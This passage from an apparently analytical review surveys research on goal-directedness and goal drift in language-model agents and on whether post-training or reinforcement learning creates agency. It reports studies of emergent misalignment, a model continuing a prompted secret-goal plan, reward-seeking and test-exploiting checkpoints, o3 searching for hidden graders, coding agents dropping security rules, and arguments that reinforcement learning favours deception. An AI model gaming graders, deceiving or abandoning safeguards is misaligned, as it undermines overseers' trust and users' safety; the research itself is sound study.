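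The researchers tested eight post-trained models: three versions of Gemini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they write of creating agents "from the base models", they mean the chat models that the agents run on.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, though both seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but did not. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, which lowered their scores.

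The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. In a test of persistence, a tower collapsed partway through and the agent could rebuild it or give up. The order was similar there, except among the Gemini models. This consistency suggests that the measure captures a fairly general trait, but all the tasks involve blocks and several share subtasks, so they are not independent tests.

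The researchers also tried to change how much effort Gemini 2.0 Flash put into the two-block task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model scored well below the predicted score.

Longer prompts don't seem to be the main reason for these shortfalls. When the researchers led Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task. A model may also take few measurements because post-training taught it to finish quickly, in which case its score would reflect a conflict between two goals rather than the lack of any goal.

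Researchers could run this test on a base model, but they would need to put worked examples in the prompt, as in ReAct, and the examples would partly determine the result. If the agent in the examples measures each block four times, a base model that predicts text well should do the same. To find out how much of the model's effort comes from the prompt, researchers could vary the number of measurements in the examples and check whether the model copies it.

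The formula also becomes unreliable for a model with little skill. If the predicted tower is 15.1 cm and the actual average is 15.2 cm by chance, the score is 2. Base models also tend to repeat themselves, and a model stuck in a loop can look very persistent. Everitt and colleagues saw weaker chat models get stuck in such loops while measuring.

### Looking for the goal inside a grid-world agent

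A behavioral score can't establish whether an agent failed because it misunderstood its surroundings, so Arghal, Chen and colleagues examined both behavior and internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained reasoning model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and had it move one square at a time toward a goal. They used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest routes and check whether each move was optimal.

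The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. It was 100% on grids without internal walls and 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the model used the goal's location rather than a fixed pattern such as always moving right.

In one version, the model needed a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Game walkthroughs usually mention a key because the player needs it, so a base model could easily have the same association.

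The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the network's internal activity. The better type of probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares overall. On 11-by-11 grids it identified 76%, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe. The better probe's top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

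On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some wrong moves would match the reconstructed map by chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, while in a maze usually only one does. This may partly explain why the match was 88% on grids with few walls and 37% in mazes.

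The model's moves also fit the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which suggests that the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

Another probe predicted the model's next moves from its activity. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using activity from afterward. With the earlier activity, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, though always guessing a common sequence, such as five moves in the same direction, would do better than random guessing.

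The evidence that the model used this information is weak. When the researchers copied in activity from a grid with a different goal or starting square, the model's moves changed only if they replaced the activity at every layer, and only at the map tokens or the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activity at the map tokens is close to giving the model a different map, so that result doesn't locate a goal inside the network.

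The study included no base model, but its method would suit one. The task needs only text and a program that carries out moves, and researchers can train probes on any model whose weights are available. OLMo-3 would be a good choice because its checkpoints are public.

A network can represent a destination and use it without post-training. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a network that other researchers had trained only to predict the next turn in random routes through Manhattan. Each route listed its origin and destination first. They found internal activity, which they call a goal compass, that encoded the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the network's route followed it over 12 moves, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but had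 great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

This is stronger causal evidence than the grid-world study provides, but the network is not a language model, and every route in its training data ended at the stated destination. The network's own routes wandered on the way to the destination, much like the training routes. Beckmann and colleagues could make them wander more or follow nearly the shortest path by adjusting a single direction in the network's internal activity. So next-token training can produce a working representation of a goal, but how directly the network pursues that goal may simply reflect its training data.

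### Drift under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal when their surroundings push them toward another. Each agent managed a fictional investment fund, with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Every stock served only one of these goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news about successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, none of which directly told it to change its goal.

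To measure drift, the researchers computed the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its goal, both in a baseline run without pressure ($\phi_b$) and in the test run ($\phi_e$). Drift through actions is

$$\max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget according to its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all post-trained. When the instructions only stated the goal, final drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. The drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal.

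Changing goals partway through was harder. The researchers told the agent to pursue profit first, as a means of eventually reducing emissions, and to switch to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters. They then measured drift over the next 10 quarters, including drift through inaction, meaning failure to sell the stocks left over from the first phase.

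Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal the longest. It never showed drift through actions in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, or roughly 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. But with the longest first phase and added pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.72 for drift through inaction, meaning that the share of its final portfolio in the wrong stocks was on average 72 percentage points higher than in the baseline. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that it kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting.

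Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift. Filling the first phase with one repeated token produced much less drift in most cases, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of such responses. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents drift by continuing the pattern of their own past behavior, though most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

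If they are right, base models should be especially prone to drift, because pretraining rewards continuing a pattern. But this measure could fail to detect that drift. A base model that chose stocks at random would invest about the same share in the right ones with and without pressure, so its measured drift would be close to 0. It would look steady only because it had no goal to abandon, much as a model that always splits its answers 50/50 looks consistent on a survey.

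Random variation would also raise the score, because the researchers count negative differences as zero before averaging. If the share varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a model with no tendency to drift would score about 0.11 on average. Researchers testing a base model would therefore first need to show that it pursues the goal without pressure. Nobody showed that GPT-4-Base was pursuing its nations' aims to begin with, so its rising escalation over 14 turns can't count as drift.

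### Inherited drift in newer models

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiment with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an instruction-tuned Qwen3-235B, and kept GPT-4o-mini for comparison. Their score uses the division of the budget at a given moment:

$$0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{right stocks} - \text{wrong stocks}}{\text{total budget}}.$$

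An agent that divides its money evenly now scores 0.5 and not 0, which makes this version better suited to base models.

All the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with almost no drift, despite pressure to lower emissions. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini after GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. When GPT-4o-mini's history began with 32 quarters under a different goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within 10 quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks.

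This resembles Pfau and Perez's test with a prompt full of bad behavior, which a steady agent should resist. By that standard, GPT-5.1 looks most like a steady agent. But unclear instructions caused some of the drift. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when it was told explicitly that its budget included the stocks it already held. The setting also mattered, since most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini when the task was to put emergency room patients in order.

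It can also be hard to decide what counts as steadiness. In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the instructions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Staying with the old goal could mean that a model holds on to its aims, or just that it continues its earlier behavior. The second explanation is more likely for Qwen3-235B, since it also continued GPT-4o-mini's drift.

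In a later test of coding agents, how readily they broke a rule depended on which value it served, which pattern-matching alone doesn't explain. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave agents a rule to follow across 12 programming tasks and put arguments against it in the code comments. When the rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini's violations rose to 100% by the ninth task, but it rarely broke a rule that put security first. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini also abandoned a rule that worked against privacy much more readily than one that protected it. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy.

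Saebo and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to values the models had learned, though the arguments on the two sides may not have been equally persuasive. Pretraining alone might also produce the same asymmetry, because in ordinary code a security reviewer's warning probably leads to a fix more often than a tip about speed leads someone to remove a safeguard. A base model would be a useful comparison, but neither follow-up included one.

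### The missing base-model test

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (2024), an interim report by the team that later measured goal drift, describes a plan to study how the stage of training affects steady pursuit, but its first results covered only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The later goal-drift study did not compare training stages either. As of late 2026, no one seems to have published results from running the capability-adjusted measure, the grid-world test or the goal-drift test on a base model.

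The closest evidence comes from the bug-fixing experiments by Qin and colleagues, who also compared two base models with their post-trained versions. The table shows rates as percentages.

| Behavior | Qwen3.5-35B base | Qwen3.5-35B post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Tested the code | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
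| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Submitted the work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |

The base models usually tested their code, but after a failed test they were only about half as likely as the post-trained models to make another valid edit. This difference matters more than the gap in testing because revising work after a setback is close to what we mean by goal-directed behavior. The base models also solved more tasks than they submitted. Qwen's base model must have fixed the bug without submitting the repair in at least 13.7% of runs, which suggests that it often failed to recognize or signal that it had finished.

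Post-training may not explain the whole difference, because the post-trained models used the standard agent program, without the opening steps and hints that the base models received. The base models were also limited to 30 steps, which may have stopped some of them before they could revise or submit their work.

The figures don't separate persistence from ability either, but Everitt and colleagues' approach could help. Researchers could give a base model the code and the failed test in a fresh prompt and ask only for the next edit. If Qwen's base model still made a valid edit about 32% of the time, its low rate in full runs would probably reflect limited ability. If the rate were much higher, the model would have the skill but fail to use it during the longer task.

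## Competing explanations of where agency comes from

Post-training seems to have made models more persistent in the bug-fixing tests, but researchers disagree about how. Some think it selects a character that the base model could already write. Others think reinforcement learning teaches the model to pursue goals, which it never had to do to predict text. A few suspect that the base network is already an agent and that existing tests fail to detect this.

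### One character selected from many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest account of the view that post-training selects a character, though they claim no originality for it. To predict text by and about many people, fictional characters and AIs, a network has to learn a wide range of characters during pretraining. Post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the response in the training data, the example changes the probability of $c$ roughly according to Bayes' rule:

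$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c).$$

Suppose a network initially assigns a probability of 90% to a competent and honest programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that these programmers have a 0.5%, 20% and 50% chance, respectively, of adding a serious security flaw nobody asked for. One example of code with such a flaw then raises the probability of the malicious programmer from 1% to 18%.

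These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the view explains emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning post-trained models such as GPT-4o to write insecure code led them to express a wish to harm people. If the user asks for insecure code, all three programmers would write it, so the training example is no longer evidence of malice. Adding such a request to the training prompts does prevent the wider misbehavior. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states.

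Marks and colleagues also cite behavior that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained human sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. This suggests that the plan's content came from pretraining text, but it is not evidence that the model had a secret goal, since the opening remark had already implied one.

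Some studies of the networks' internal activity compare base and post-trained models directly. Lu and colleagues found a direction in post-trained models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers could detect emotion from base models' activity as well as from that of instruction-tuned versions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who extracted the cruelty direction from early checkpoints, found that post-training suppressed such traits mainly at the DPO stage.

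This is good evidence that post-trained networks reuse concepts from pretraining, but weaker evidence about agency, because a network with goals of its own would probably reuse those concepts too. Marks and colleagues add that reused concepts may be the easiest ones for current methods to find, which would bias the evidence toward reuse.

Post-training can make a model more or less responsive to other characters. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares how strongly a persona's attributes affect base and post-trained models. The average effect after post-training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model. In OLMo-3, SFT strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. The effects generally kept their direction, as we would expect if post-training adjusts what the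 model learned in pretraining.

### Does all the agency belong to the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. They are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's agency. In the "operating system" view, at one extreme, the network runs a simulation and has no aims of its own. In the "shoggoth" view, at the other extreme and named after a fictional monster, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons.

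The "router" view falls between these and holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters. For example, if a company trained a model to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters had that goal.

Without chat formatting, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, continued a request for a poem about cats with the metadata of a notebook file. Marks and colleagues take such results as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

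In a coin-flip test, the prompt showed a user describing two tasks and saying a coin would decide between them, and it ended just before the outcome. In one case, heads meant a probability problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice.

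The researchers repeated the test with 50 variants, pairing each of five tasks that Sonnet 4.5 likes with each of five that it dislikes, and swapping heads and tails. Sonnet 4.5 systematically favored the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%. Post-training therefore did more than teach the network what the Assistant says. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. Alternatively, the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters, or the network may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers.

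In the forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite of much of its evidence just as easily. For example, most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that stayed harmless after training on it would also have seemed to fit. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training data looked deliberate, and that the relevant test was whether malice became more likely than before. The commenter agreed that the result with bird names was harder to explain away.

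The objection is partly right, because the prediction depends on probabilities that nobody measured beforehand. In the invented example, the careless programmer ends up with a probability of 65%, far higher than the malicious one's. Researchers could estimate the real probabilities by having a base model continue texts whose authors write such code, and then predict the effect of fine-tuning before running it.

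Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the work, acknowledges two main uncertainties, which are how completely the model explains AI behavior and whether it will remain a good model. Marks and colleagues think much more post-training could create agency that doesn't belong to any character.

### Goals built by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce goal pursuit without any characters to copy. Networks trained from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing a human game. Marks and colleagues accept this, but they expect a language model to reuse the characters it already has, because that is a simpler way to fit the post-training data.

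Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is less confident that this will last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI has only two practical ways to do impressive things. It can imitate people who know how, or it can want some outcome and search for actions that bring it about. He calls the second consequentialism and thinks reinforcement learning is one of its main sources. In the earlier *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that a pretrained model imitates human text without wanting to imitate anything.

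Byrnes also thinks that today's models still owe nearly all their abilities to pretraining. He illustrates this with made-up chances that a model will write a correct proof: $10^{-50}$ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. Measured in bits, the contributions of pretraining and post-training are

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156 \quad\text{and}\quad \log_2\frac{0.3}{0.001} \approx 8.$$

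By these figures, pretraining supplies about 95% of the bits. But the other 8 bits make success 300 times as likely, and a change that large could easily determine which of several behaviors a model usually shows, and therefore what its goals appear to be.

Byrnes traces the danger to what each training stage can select. Human text contains far more lasting kindness than kindness that precedes a betrayal, so a pretrained model should mostly write the lasting kind. RLHF removes rude and incoherent responses, but it can't distinguish the two kinds of kindness because they look the same until an opportunity for betrayal arises. RLVR rewards success however the model achieves it, which should favor deception wherever deception works. He supports this last step mainly with theory, and also with users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He does not think current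 models are generally scheming.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, provide much better evidence that reinforcement learning changes what a model pursues. They tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. For each test, they fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards one way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different way. The other set reverses these preferences. For a coding style $f$, the grader gap is

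$$\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader opposes } f).$$

If the two copies use the style 70% and 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that ignored both authorities would score about 0, and one that followed the other authority would score below 0.

The gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while preferences between the other authorities stayed close to zero. The late checkpoint was also much more likely to base its honesty on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, the researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that another team had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. That version's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

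This tendency is close to a goal that persists across tasks, which the experiments on mathematical reasoning could not detect. But Højmark and colleagues did not test a base model, so their results can't show how much of the tendency existed before reinforcement learning. The results also don't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

A character could also behave this way, since pretraining text includes plenty of students who care only about their marks. In a related study of the same o3 training, OpenAI found that the model reasoned more about rewards and oversight but never took on a misaligned persona. This is evidence against a villainous character, but not against one like an anxious student.

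*The persona selection model* may also describe only part of what happens during heavy reinforcement learning. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that such training builds mechanisms for generating and choosing answers, and that these have little to do with any character. For example, if a baby is in the way of a robot that wants to make coffee, a robot with a kind character would either not think of kicking the baby or reject the idea. A robot with a cruel character would use the same procedure of listing options and picking the best.

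Another possibility is that reinforcement learning gradually distorts the Assistant until it no longer resembles any character in the pretraining text. A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* defended this view, and a coauthor of the paper replied that it is hard to distinguish a character's goals from the network's own using current evidence.

### Agency that existing tests fail to reveal

In a footnote, Marks and colleagues mention the view that a base network is already an agent and uses its predictions for its own ends, but they call it especially extreme and don't discuss it further. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes an argument that could support part of this view. It compares a language model to an actress who learns to predict every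 drunk in a bar. She would not become drunk herself, because that would make her predictions worse. The supplement argues that a network trained to predict people should likewise work very differently from them internally.

That is a good reason not to assume that the network resembles its characters, but it doesn't show that the network has goals. The machinery that predicts what a drunk would say could be nothing like a drunk and still have no goals. Pretraining also gives a network no reward for changing anything outside the text, so anyone who holds this view needs to explain where such a goal would come from.

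Failure to find agency in base models is also limited evidence that they lack it. In one online discussion, a participant argued that pretraining had not taught models to be agents. Asking models to think step by step had improved their answers almost as soon as people tried it, but no similar prompt, such as telling a model to be obsessed with its goal, had made models into good agents. Another participant replied that prompts had not produced long, exploratory reasoning either. Reinforcement learning had, and about 1,000 examples were then enough to bring it out in other models. A base model might be equally close to agency without anyone knowing which examples would bring it out.

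The first participant answered that if pretraining taught such skills, they should have become visible in some model, and that there was no particular reason to expect them only in models larger than any that had been built. Unless we expect the skills to become visible at some point, no result could ever count against hidden agency. The second participant also accepted that an ability nobody can draw out can't control what a base model does. The second participant's argument therefore supports a hidden ability to act as an agent much better than it supports a goal that already influences the model's behavior.

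Researchers could test for the hidden ability by training a base model on a few records of agents doing household tasks, then testing it on software tasks. If the skill transferred widely, that would suggest that pretraining had supplied most of it, but the model might only have learned which character to portray. To show that the network itself has agency, researchers would have to find the same aim across unrelated characters.

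The coin-flip test comes close to this, and the base model showed no clear preference. But the researchers chose the tasks based on Sonnet 4.5's preferences, and a base network might have different ones.

### Predictions for base and tuned models

The people who hold these views have not spelled out most of the predictions below, but they follow fairly directly.

| Comparison of a base model with its tuned version | Post-training selects a character | Reinforcement learning builds goals | The base network is already an agent |
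|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of preferences | The base model is coherent once the prompt describes one character in detail; the tuned model is coherent without this help | Coherence rises mainly during reinforcement learning, and a detailed character does not close the gap | The base model has one stable ranking under every character, and better tests would find it |
| Planning | Both plan as the characters they write would, using much the same machinery | The tuned model plans further toward results, using partly new machinery | The base model already plans toward ends that its characters do not share |
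| Change of character with the prompt | Goals change with the character in both models, though the tuned one returns to the Assistant by default | The tuned model keeps seeking reward under different characters, but the base model does not | The character changes in both models, but the network's aim does not |
| Persistence when the prompt gives no goal | The base model follows whatever the text suggests; the tuned model does what an assistant would do without a request | The tuned model looks for something to complete or a score to raise; the base model drifts | Both keep steering toward the same outcome |

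As with the survey questions on euthanasia, a base model's preferences could look incoherent just because the prompt doesn't specify who is answering. If so, a firm preference should appear once the prompt describes one character. If the network had its own ranking, the same preference would appear whichever character the prompt described.

The persona selection model is compatible with large changes of character in a tuned model. Marks and colleagues say that post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and that the prompt provides further evidence about which one to write. This is how they explain why many examples of the Assistant answering harmful requests can get it to answer another. A tuned model that kept trying to satisfy a grader, even while writing characters with no interest in doing so, would be much harder to explain without goals learned in reinforcement learning.

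The difference should be clearest when a model has tools but no task. A helpful assistant might ask what the user wants or wait for instructions. A model that had learned to seek reward through reinforcement learning might search the files for hidden tests. OpenAI reports that o3 searched more often for a grader it assumed existed as its training went on. But o3 had tasks to complete, so the behavior may depend on having something to submit.
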